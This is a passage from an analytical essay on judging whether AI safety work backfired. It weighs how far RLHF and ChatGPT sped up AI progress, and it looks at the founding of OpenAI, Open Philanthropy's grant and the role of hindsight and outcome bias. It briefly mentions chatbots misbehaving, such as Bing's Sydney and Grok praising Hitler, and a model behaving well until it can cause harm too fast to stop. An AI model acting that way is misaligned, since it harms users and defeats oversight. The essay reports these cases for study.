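8. If the list is too long to research, keep every large entry and draw the others at random. If 30 of 150 smaller entries remain, each one counts five times in the share.
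9. Publish the final list, and only then look for verdicts. Apply each verdict only to the entry it is about, and leave entries that nobody has judged on the list.
10. Put any intervention that turns up later in an appendix, and don't include it in the main share.

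## Estimating what would have happened otherwise

After reaching a verdict on each listed intervention, an evaluator still has to ask what would have happened without it. AI safety has no placebo group, so the evaluator has to estimate this counterfactual, and there are three main ways to do so.

*Replacement* is the question of who else would have taken the action, and how much later. If a rival would have published the same method nine months later, the original team brought it forward by nine months at most.

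*Input accounting* asks how much money, talent or computing power the action added to AI development, and how much faster that made AI progress.

*Comparison* looks at similar people or companies who did not act. According to *What just happened?*, a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, more than a year before it became mainstream. She did not publicise it widely, apparently because she feared speeding up AI. If that is right, publishing the idea could have brought its widespread use forward by about a year.

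The best-documented case for trying out these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Why safety researchers built RLHF

A newly trained language model only predicts text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers can improve it by having people write good answers for it to imitate, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*. RLHF usually comes after that and has three steps:

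1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every answer a score. If answers A and B score *r*(A) and *r*(B), it predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). Equal scores mean 50 percent, and a lead of one point means 73 percent.
3. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

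People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, and the reward model can score far more answers than anyone has time to read.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. The alternatives included writing down human values as a formula.

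He didn't expect the simple version to be enough. People struggle to judge the consequences of an action, and a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He had ideas for fixing these problems, but they all required a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong if it worked. He hoped that a working version would get them to study its flaws.

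### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The first project, on simple tasks in toy environments, went surprisingly well. A language model prototype that year did not look promising enough to scale up.

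Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to put it into production, which resulted in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT.

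John Schulman's team built ChatGPT. Ngo understands that many of ChatGPT's ideas and techniques came from InstructGPT and much of its code came from WebGPT. A researcher who was around the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

This history shows that the safety project contributed to the product, but not how much later a similar product would have appeared without the project.

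### The argument over $10 billion

Christiano's defence was that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. He also expected safety research to account for only a small part of overall AI progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up.

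Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also said that no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. DeepMind had used RLHF for its chatbot Sparrow, but Irving led that project, so it isn't independent evidence either.

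Christiano replied that the models had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that most people hadn't noticed until OpenAI released an easy-to-use chatbot. Even without it, he thought, people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He could see why someone might call the launch "a really destructive decision", but he didn't accept that it had added $10 billion that nobody would otherwise have invested.

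They came closer to agreeing once they discussed total AI investment. Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, including what companies like Google spent internally. He thought this could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. By that estimate, products could account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT had to be responsible for only 8 to 20 percent of that to have added $10 billion in investment.

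Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had increased it by 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, compared with Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks.

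### Turning dollars into weeks

Neither of them gave a formula, but a simple one comes close to their results:

> time saved ≈ extra share of inputs × responsiveness of progress to inputs × time remaining

*Responsiveness* is the percentage by which AI progress speeds up when inputs rise by 1 percent. It is probably below 1, because extra money can't immediately produce more good researchers or chip factories. Suppose inputs rise by 3 percent, responsiveness is 0.2, and AGI is ten years (520 weeks) away. Progress is then 0.6 percent faster, so AGI arrives about three weeks sooner (0.03 × 0.2 × 520 = 3.1).

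This assumes the extra 3 percent continues for all ten years. If it lasts only one year, the saving is 0.03 × 0.2 × 52 = 0.3 weeks, or about two days.

Christiano didn't state what responsiveness or time remaining he assumed, but their product has to be roughly 40 to 50 weeks for a 2 to 5 percent increase to save one or two weeks. A responsiveness of 0.1 with eight to ten years remaining would fit, as would 0.2 with four or five years.

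Habryka mainly disagreed about the extra share of inputs. He thought the $10 billion would go towards AGI much more directly than most AI spending, and so would speed it up three to five times as much. This turns 2 to 5 percent into 6 to 25 percent. Combined with the values implied by Christiano's estimate, it gives a speedup of about 2 to 13 weeks. Habryka's own estimate was higher partly because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more.

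The formula gives the effect of ChatGPT. To get the effect of RLHF, an evaluator has to multiply the result by the share of ChatGPT's impact that depended on RLHF. The two men disagreed even more about that share.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect of each extra dollar | No adjustment | 3–5 times the average |
| Time by which ChatGPT brought AGI forward | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
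| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small | At least half |

By Habryka's figures, RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks through ChatGPT. In a footnote, Christiano gives a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

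They hardly discussed responsiveness, although nobody knows its value and doubling it would double both estimates. Another commenter questioned the total, guessing that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion in 2023. If that were the total, $10 billion would be a 20 percent increase. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion as a plausible part of a much larger sum, so he would have to lower that figure too.

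So both sides accept that RLHF brought AI forward, by somewhere between a few days and a few months. How much harm that does depends on which weeks are lost. Christiano argued that making the world notice AI a week earlier does little harm, because few people were working on the risk in an average week of 2018. That holds if everything afterwards also happens a week earlier. If the world notices AI at the same time but AGI arrives a week sooner, the lost week comes from the period just before AGI, when more people are working on the risk. With a field of 1,100 full-time workers, that is about 21 person-years of safety work.

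### Could OpenAI have managed without RLHF?

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good examples of dialogue. He cited people who had compared answers from two OpenAI models and found a real but modest difference. One model, text-davinci-002, had supervised fine-tuning, and the other, text-davinci-003, had RLHF. One reader objected that a model's average quality on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how it behaves when hostile users try to make it misbehave, and that such behavior matters a lot to a company worried about its reputation.

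Another comparison soon came from Bing's chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which Microsoft released in February 2023, apparently without RLHF. Some of its replies were fairly unhinged. Habryka called it "economically unviable" and took this as evidence that RLHF had mattered a lot. But the claim about its training was an outsider's guess, and Microsoft may have just trained it badly. Another participant noted that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. If Sydney's training data also differed in quality from ChatGPT's, comparing the two can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

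Ngo added two pieces of evidence in 2026. One is OpenAI's report that its human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and having more of them usually makes it more capable. If RLHF can make up for a hundredfold difference in size, it is probably more than a minor improvement.

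Ngo says that the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning, but he added this to OpenAI's sentence, which mentions only "a 175B GPT-3 model". This matters because if the larger model had no fine-tuning, the result shows that some kind of fine-tuning is valuable, which Christiano never denied.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, also thinks the result is probably overfitted, because OpenAI trained InstructGPT to satisfy its raters and then asked raters to judge it. Ordinary users might have preferred the small model less strongly, or not at all. Ngo finds this plausible but says it doesn't change his point much. Her objection still weakens this evidence, because the dispute is about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success with the public.

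The other evidence is a remark about Sparrow by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Hassabis had no stake in Christiano's defence. His initial doubts also suggest that DeepMind might not have tried the method so soon without Irving's team, which makes RLHF look harder to replace.

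One reader of the 2023 exchange suggested that RLHF is only slightly better than supervised training at producing good answers, but much better at preventing bad ones. That would explain most of this evidence. It would also mean RLHF did less to make ChatGPT impressive than to make OpenAI willing to release it.

### Investment since 2023

AI investment has grown greatly since that exchange. According to figures Ngo cites, it accounted for 39 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Their spending is hundreds of billions of dollars a year, comparable to Habryka's 2023 guess for worldwide AI investment.

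The estimate of $10 billion for ChatGPT's effect was far too low if ChatGPT caused this boom, but may have been too high if the boom would have happened anyway. The amount invested can't show which is true, but the replacement method can at least set a limit on the effect.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that GPT-4's release would have started the same boom, ChatGPT brought AGI forward by at most 15 weeks, however much money followed, because the same events would otherwise have happened 15 weeks later. The true figure would be lower, since some progress, such as better chip designs, would have continued in the meantime. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is close to this limit, and Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is well below it.

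The limit fails if the boom depended on something GPT-4 alone could not have provided. For example, Google might not have panicked about a model OpenAI sold mainly to software developers. The limit also applies only to the effect of the launch, not to that of RLHF, because OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-4 too. The limit for RLHF is the time others would have taken to develop it or a good enough substitute.

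### "Someone else would have done it"

Christiano thought somebody else would probably have developed RLHF. He pointed to Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said RLHF teams at organisations unconnected to Christiano would be stronger evidence.

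The argument that someone else would have built a technology anyway fails if that someone else is relying on the same argument. In an invented example, three safety-minded teams could each build a chatbot, finishing three months apart, and a team with no connection to them would finish 24 months after the first. If only the first team holds back, the chatbot arrives three months later, but if all three hold back, it arrives 24 months later. The first team can truthfully say that it made only three months' difference, and the other two that they made none, although together they brought the chatbot forward by two years.

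An evaluator should estimate the effect of removing one team and also the effect of removing every team that would have reasoned the same way. Ngo similarly says that people deciding what to work on should assume they are choosing for a much wider group than themselves, partly because others will copy them or reach the same decision for the same reasons.

The joint estimate depends on how quickly outsiders would have reached the same capabilities. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a forum reply to Ngo's essays, uses an index of AI capabilities from the research organisation Epoch AI to show how fragile the lead of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic has been. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 equalled OpenAI's o3.

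This is good evidence that rivals can copy a successful approach quickly, but it doesn't show that they would have found it themselves. Meta and xAI already knew that large language models trained with human feedback could attract millions of users. LaMDA is better evidence for replacement, because Google had a conversational model by early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

An evaluator has to apply the same delay to benefits and harms. A commenter on *What just happened?* called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count an action's good effects as counterfactual but not its bad ones. Habryka made a similar complaint in 2023. He recalled people defending RLHF research by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the later defence that it would have happened anyway.

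Christiano's position was more consistent. He had always expected somebody to develop RLHF, but thought that developing it before it mattered commercially would give safety researchers an early start on whatever came next. If so, the early work could do a lot of good and little harm.

That benefit depends on the next step happening, and Christiano admitted that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to start producing interesting results with much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since researchers could have worked on other things until someone else developed RLHF. Ngo concluded in 2026 that, to a first approximation, the next step never happened. This weakens the case that RLHF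 did good more than any of the estimates of lost weeks do.

### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

Christiano also applied the overhang argument to RLHF. He thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have jumped when they realised their mistake. He expected overhang effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down.

This adds another term to the calculation:

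> net time lost = time lost at first × (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the fraction of the initial loss that slower progress later offsets. If RLHF initially caused a loss of ten weeks, the net loss is two weeks when *c* is 0.8 and ten weeks when *c* is zero. Early progress can also speed up later progress, for instance by attracting investors and talented people, which makes *c* negative. If *c* is −0.5, the loss grows from ten weeks to 15.

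For *c* to be high, AI must later face a bottleneck that the early progress doesn't ease. Ngo thinks the candidates for such a bottleneck kept running out, since some safety advocates in Washington even worked on getting US visas for AI researchers. He calls the result a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the bottleneck is always whatever safety people haven't yet decided to work on.

The supply of chips was the strongest candidate left, but money from the boom has been funding more of them. Ngo reports that Situational Awareness, an investment fund with roots in the AI safety world, recently put $400 million into removing an important bottleneck in chip production. He also remembers Sam Altman arguing that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the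 overhang.

Factories take years to build, so *c* may still be above zero. We could test this by comparing forecasts of chip production made before November 2022 with actual production. If production closely followed the forecasts, the boom didn't loosen the limit, and Christiano's argument is stronger than it now looks. If production far exceeded them, at least part of the lost time can't be recovered.

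### A world without safety-minded AI companies

The same methods apply to the much larger question of how the world would look if people worried about AI safety had never founded or led an AI company. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would not exist, or would be very different.

The case for preferring that world is that AI might have developed much more slowly. Google, Microsoft and Facebook had other uses for machine learning, such as advertising and translation, and might not have bet so heavily on large language models. They would also have had no small, ambitious companies to race against. A technology can be neglected if nobody is excited about it, as solar power was for a couple of decades.

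People who think that world would be worse doubt the delay would have been long. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in science fiction and introductory philosophy, and computers were getting cheaper every year. Somebody would eventually have noticed that larger language models work better. By then chips would have been cheaper and more plentiful, so capabilities might have jumped more suddenly, though the delay would also have reduced investment in chips, which weakens this effect. The companies in charge would probably have treated a model's bad behaviour as ordinary software faults to patch one at a time, rather than as a warning about more capable systems.

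The behaviour of other AI companies gives some indication of what would have happened without the safety interventions. In July 2025, the month xAI released Grok 4, the company's chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". But xAI developed in a market that OpenAI had created, and its owner had helped found OpenAI. It might have been more careful without the competition, or less careful if it had no safety methods to copy from other companies.

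Critics of the companies usually imagine a world without them in which people worried about AI work as academics, campaigners or regulators. Defenders often imagine a world without the worry either, so nobody gives a warning when the models become powerful. The second world looks much worse, but mostly because it lacks the warnings, not because it lacks the companies. To judge the founding of OpenAI or Anthropic, an evaluator should remove only the company and estimate what its founders and staff would have done instead.

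Even then the answer would be very uncertain. Guesses on forums about how far behind AI would be without the safety community's influence range from six months to possibly more than a decade. Founding these companies lost little time if the true figure is near six months, and any safety benefit could easily have outweighed that loss. If it is a decade or more, the companies would have to have made AI far safer to justify the lost years.

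## Separating a bad decision from a bad outcome

Even if OpenAI has done net harm, after allowing for the chance that a similar company would have arisen anyway, its founders and funders may have made a reasonable bet and lost. People looking back at a lost bet tend to overestimate how foreseeable the result was (*hindsight bias*). They also tend to think worse of the decision because of the result, even when they know exactly what the odds were (*outcome bias*).

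Both biases can affect the reversal share because verdicts often mix the claim that an action did harm with the claim that anyone could have foreseen it. An evaluator who can't separate these claims may treat anger at a decision as evidence that it did harm.

### A war that seemed predictable afterwards

Baruch Fischhoff's founding experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an event they probably didn't know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The facts supported more than one outcome. The Gurkhas, for example, had only about 12,000 men but were fighting in mountains that suited their tactics.

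One group estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence that gave one of the endings as the true one, so three of these groups read something false. The English-speaking students gave these average estimates:

| Ending | Group with no ending | Group given this ending as true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real ending) | 34% | 57% |
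| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The estimate rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, so the effects for the war were larger than most. Knowing the ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The effect was strongest for endings that had seemed unlikely.

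The outcome the students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave the most weight to a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who read that the Gurkhas had won thought it fairly unimportant. Similarly, someone rereading OpenAI's early statements today could easily find a clear warning in a sentence that nobody had reason to notice in 2015.

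Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and overestimated by 8.7 points. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. If a critic remembers knowing all along that OpenAI would do harm, that memory is therefore poor evidence unless the critic wrote the prediction down at the time.

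FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures among recent attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues had the success in 2021, when they repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect size (*d*) of 0.60. This means the gap between the groups was 0.6 times the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same team repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

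In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) preregistered their method and analysis, then repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference, but an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons showed a small effect of 0.12. The other failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, also looked at symptoms of depression, so the two studies may not be fully independent.

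Hindsight bias probably exists, but its size is uncertain. Fischhoff's average suggests halving the odds as a rough correction. Someone who now says a harm had a 50 percent chance of happening (odds of 1 to 1) would lower that to 33 percent (1 to 2). If the Brazilian result is closer to the truth, even this correction is too large.

Learning an outcome can also justify some change of mind. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four very similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge should raise the estimate of their chances in such wars above 50 percent. Similarly, OpenAI's history is fair evidence about the next safety-minded AI company, but OpenAI's founders didn't have that evidence in 2015.

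### The same operation, rated twice

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether a bad result changes people's opinion of a decision even when they know the odds. Twenty students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate.

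The students rated the doctor's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the average gap was 0.70 points. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the result, seven said no, though those seven had shown the bias.

People even give credit or blame for results that never happened. In a later experiment with gambles, participants judged a decision more favorably if the option the gambler turned down would have paid less. This matters for decisions not to act, such as Anthropic's choice not to release Claude before ChatGPT. Opinions of that choice may depend on what people now imagine an earlier release would have done.

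Another experiment, with 111 students, used an imaginary partner who drew a card from a deck of unknown composition and then one from an ordinary deck, winning money for each red card. Drawing a red card first was a reason to stay with the unknown deck, and drawing a black one was a reason to leave it. The partner always left, so the losing partner had made a better choice than the winning one. But 13 students became more willing to let a winning partner decide for them and only one became less willing. With a losing partner, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

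Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case in a preregistered study with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, an effect size of 1.10. When the patient made the decision, the effect size was 0.77. This is much firmer evidence than the original study of 20 students, although it comes from a single story. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the result, so the study can't show whether success raises opinions or failure lowers them.

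Unlike the students in 1988, most participants thought they should take the result into account, so part of the gap may reflect a considered opinion about how to judge decisions. The 44 people who thought they shouldn't consider the result still showed an effect of 0.64, but that estimate is rough because the group is so small.

A bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a decision-maker often knows things that a judge doesn't, and may have a motive to hide them. The result is then a clue to what the decision-maker knew. OpenAI's founders, for example, knew more about their own intentions than any outsider did. The judge is biased if they count the result again after using it to infer what the decision-maker knew.

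### A procedure for judging old decisions

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the research that followed Fischhoff's paper. Helping people to reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which outcome bias fell when people thought about a decision-maker's intentions before judging the decision. Both findings suggest that an evaluator should work in this order:

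1. Collect documents from before the outcome, including the announcement, any published reasons and the replies to critics.
2. List every objection then on record, with its date and the particular harm it predicted. Keep the objections that now look silly or irrelevant.
3. Write down the odds that a careful person could have given for each main benefit and harm, and a rough size for each. Use ranges, and include what else the decision-maker could have done.
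4. Only then read the verdicts. Record whether the decision was sound separately from whether it did harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant has a 10 percent chance of preventing 100 units of harm and a 30 percent chance of causing 20 units. Its expected effect is 0.1 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = +4 units, so it is a good bet, even though it is three times as likely to do harm as good. If the chance of success is only 5 percent, the expected effect is −1 unit and the grant is a bad bet. Small disagreements about the odds can change whether the decision looks good, so whoever makes the decision should write down the odds before anyone looks at the result.

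The third step is hardest in famous cases, because everyone who knows the field also knows what happened. An evaluator could remove the names from the documents and give them to coders who don't follow AI. The evaluator could also mix famous cases with obscure grants, so that the coders don't know which ones critics have condemned.

Written records may not change how people feel about a result. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study of 351 researchers who presented posters at conferences. There was almost no correlation (−0.01) between how expected they said their findings were and whether they had preregistered the work. The researchers had chosen whether to preregister, so this isn't a clean test. The procedure relies on documents because other people can check them, whatever the evaluator feels.

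### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit that planned to build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and publish its research. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no individual or small group would have superhuman power.

Several people objected to OpenAI's launch almost at once, for very different reasons. The philosopher Patrick Lin (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015) asked who would define a good outcome and doubted that removing the profit motive would remove every danger. Lawrence (2015), in *OpenAI won’t benefit humanity without data-sharing*, reported that AI experts welcomed the launch, but he thought open algorithms were only a first step and, like Lin, did not warn about a race.

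The best-known objection, Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), appeared on Slate Star Codex within a week. Alexander thought openness made most sense if AI improved gradually and the main question was who controlled it. But he took seriously the possibility of a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human within weeks. There would then be no time to use good AIs to counterbalance a dangerous one.

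Alexander compared AI to nuclear weapons, as did *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), a post on a personal blog. The blogger hadn't worried about a killer AI before OpenAI existed but now did.

Other people defended openness. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that he wanted public opinion to be overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people in AI safety disagreed about the question, and that many had good reason to fear a concentration of power. The question was still openly disputed in 2016, so OpenAI had not ignored a consensus against openness.

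OpenAI's founders also knew about Alexander's argument. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published in March 2024, Ilya Sutskever accepted that open-sourcing everything could help someone unscrupulous if a hard takeoff occurred. He wrote that as AI got closer "it will make sense to start being less open" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. People who had believed the public promise of openness may well feel misled, but the email shows that the founders had considered the objection and had a plan for it.

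OpenAI did become less open, and its critics now mostly allege a different harm, that it started or sped up a commercial race. Alexander's warning about openness was reasonable, but in it he did not predict ChatGPT and the investment that followed.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work Alexander was drawing on, came closer. He warned that openness about source code and science could tighten competition, so that whoever won the race to advanced AI might have to do without safety measures. O'Reilly's *Four short links* quoted this warning from the abstract of his paper in May 2016. The closest warning about OpenAI itself came in 2017, in Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. Hoffman argued that people now saw OpenAI as a credible competitor to DeepMind, and that this made DeepMind more dangerous. He added that OpenAI's published results would make it easier to create further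 competitors, some of which might care less about safety.

Both of these came after the founding, so the founders could not have considered them in December 2015. But Bostrom had already discussed races between AI projects in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and OpenAI was meant to be a well-funded rival to Google's laboratory. A careful person might have given a 30 to 50 percent chance that OpenAI would intensify competition. That guess is made with hindsight, and halving the odds to correct for that lowers it to between 18 and 33 percent. A boom as large as the one that followed ChatGPT would have looked much less likely. The risk of a race was large enough that the founders should have addressed it publicly, but not so large that founding OpenAI was plainly reckless.

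### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

The grant is easier to judge because the funder published its reasons. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) recommended $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member. The foundation wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", rather than on what OpenAI would do with the money.

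Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few organisations in industry would be essential for making safety research respectable and for shaping policy if transformative AI came soon. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk. It said it was willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact.

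This reasoning allows for failure, and part of it looks better now than it did in 2017, because OpenAI did become extraordinarily important. Someone who thinks the grant did harm can still credit Open Philanthropy for forecasting this when it was far from obvious.

The page also discusses risk, but mostly the risk of choosing the wrong strategy for distributing AI. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on openness because it thought institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. It listed Alexander's essay among its three sources. Open Philanthropy believed OpenAI had since moved towards its view, and it was no longer aware of any clear disagreements between them.

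The main text doesn't discuss whether the grant might speed up AI or make a race more likely, though Bostrom's paper had been out for ten months. It notes that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, and treats this as a reason to be involved. This omission is a serious gap in the published case for a grant meant to reduce risk.

The page may not show everything Open Philanthropy considered. It is a summary, the person who investigated the grant didn't write it, and OpenAI staff reviewed it before publication. Open Philanthropy also said that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be prohibitively difficult. Its staff may have discussed acceleration in private and concluded that the effect was small, since OpenAI had other large sources of money. That conclusion would have been defensible. But Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI's staff, which the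 page discloses, are a reason to want to see the reasoning rather than assume it exists.

Open Philanthropy set itself a good test. It planned to review in depth, after three years, whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was helping it to become one. Someone who later looked found no published review, and no further grants to OpenAI in the foundation's database. The lack of a renewal proves little, because OpenAI had set up a for-profit company in 2019 and could raise money elsewhere.

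In 2023, Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Open Philanthropy had wanted the board seat to help with governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been net negative. He also told 80,000 Hours that his ultimate impact may turn out to be negative, but he was talking about all his work, not this grant specifically. In 2026 he published a detailed account of the drawbacks of Anthropic's old scaling policy. A similar account of the OpenAI grant, with the internal documents from 2017, would do more to settle the question than any outsider's guess.

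One critic on a forum wanted objective third parties to re-examine potentially every major decision involving the people responsible, including Karnofsky and Christiano. An independent review might be useful, but the commenter was inferring people's general judgement from one bad result, as Baron and Hershey's participants did. In one of their experiments, people predicted that a doctor would be more competent in future if an earlier patient had done well, even though they knew the doctor had no control over the result. Richard Ngo's criticism, also from 2026, is fairer in this respect because it mostly concerns what safety researchers did while at OpenAI.

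### DeepMind's origins

DeepMind dates from 2010, so it falls outside the period of the count, but people tell a similar story about it, in which those who feared AI helped to fund one of the companies that built it. Shane Legg, one of its founders, was already worried about the risks of advanced AI. The founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute that later became MIRI.

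The introduction was a small decision with an enormous outcome. Conference organisers introduce people all the time, and few of those meetings change anything. To call this one a mistake, a critic would have to show that the organisers had reason to expect an unusual result, or that they should have had a policy of keeping AI founders away from investors. Legg's choice to start the company is a better target for criticism, because he knew the danger and had far more control over what followed. But judging him fairly would require a record of his reasons and the objections people put to him at the time, like the one that exists for OpenAI.

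### Foresight or luck?

The objections to OpenAI could be evidence that thoughtful people foresaw the harm and the founders and funders went ahead regardless. But a new organisation with famous backers may have attracted all sorts of criticism, and people now remember the critics who turned out to be right. Lin's question about who defines a good outcome gets much less attention than Hoffman's warning about competition, though in 2017 it wasn't obvious which would matter more.

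The dates weaken the strongest form of the first reading. Hoffman's post was probably too late to affect a grant that Open Philanthropy announced in March 2017. Alexander's essay reached the founders and the funder in time, and both responded to it. The best evidence of neglect is that Open Philanthropy didn't answer the competition argument in its main text, although Bostrom had already published it.

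The critics' other warnings would provide a better test. An evaluator could read everything Alexander, Hoffman and Bostrom published before November 2022, list each warning that a particular action would do harm, and count how many came true. The list should also include harmful actions they did not warn about and harmless ones they did not criticize. Otherwise, a critic who condemns everything could appear to have good foresight.

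Suppose 20 percent of interventions do harm (all figures here are invented). If a critic warns about 80 percent of the harmful ones and 60 percent of the rest, a warning raises the chance of harm only from 20 to 25 percent, and a funder could reasonably note the warning and proceed. If the critic warns about 60 percent of the harmful ones but only 10 percent of the rest, a warning raises the chance to 60 percent, and a funder who ignores it has made a bad decision even if the grant turns out well.

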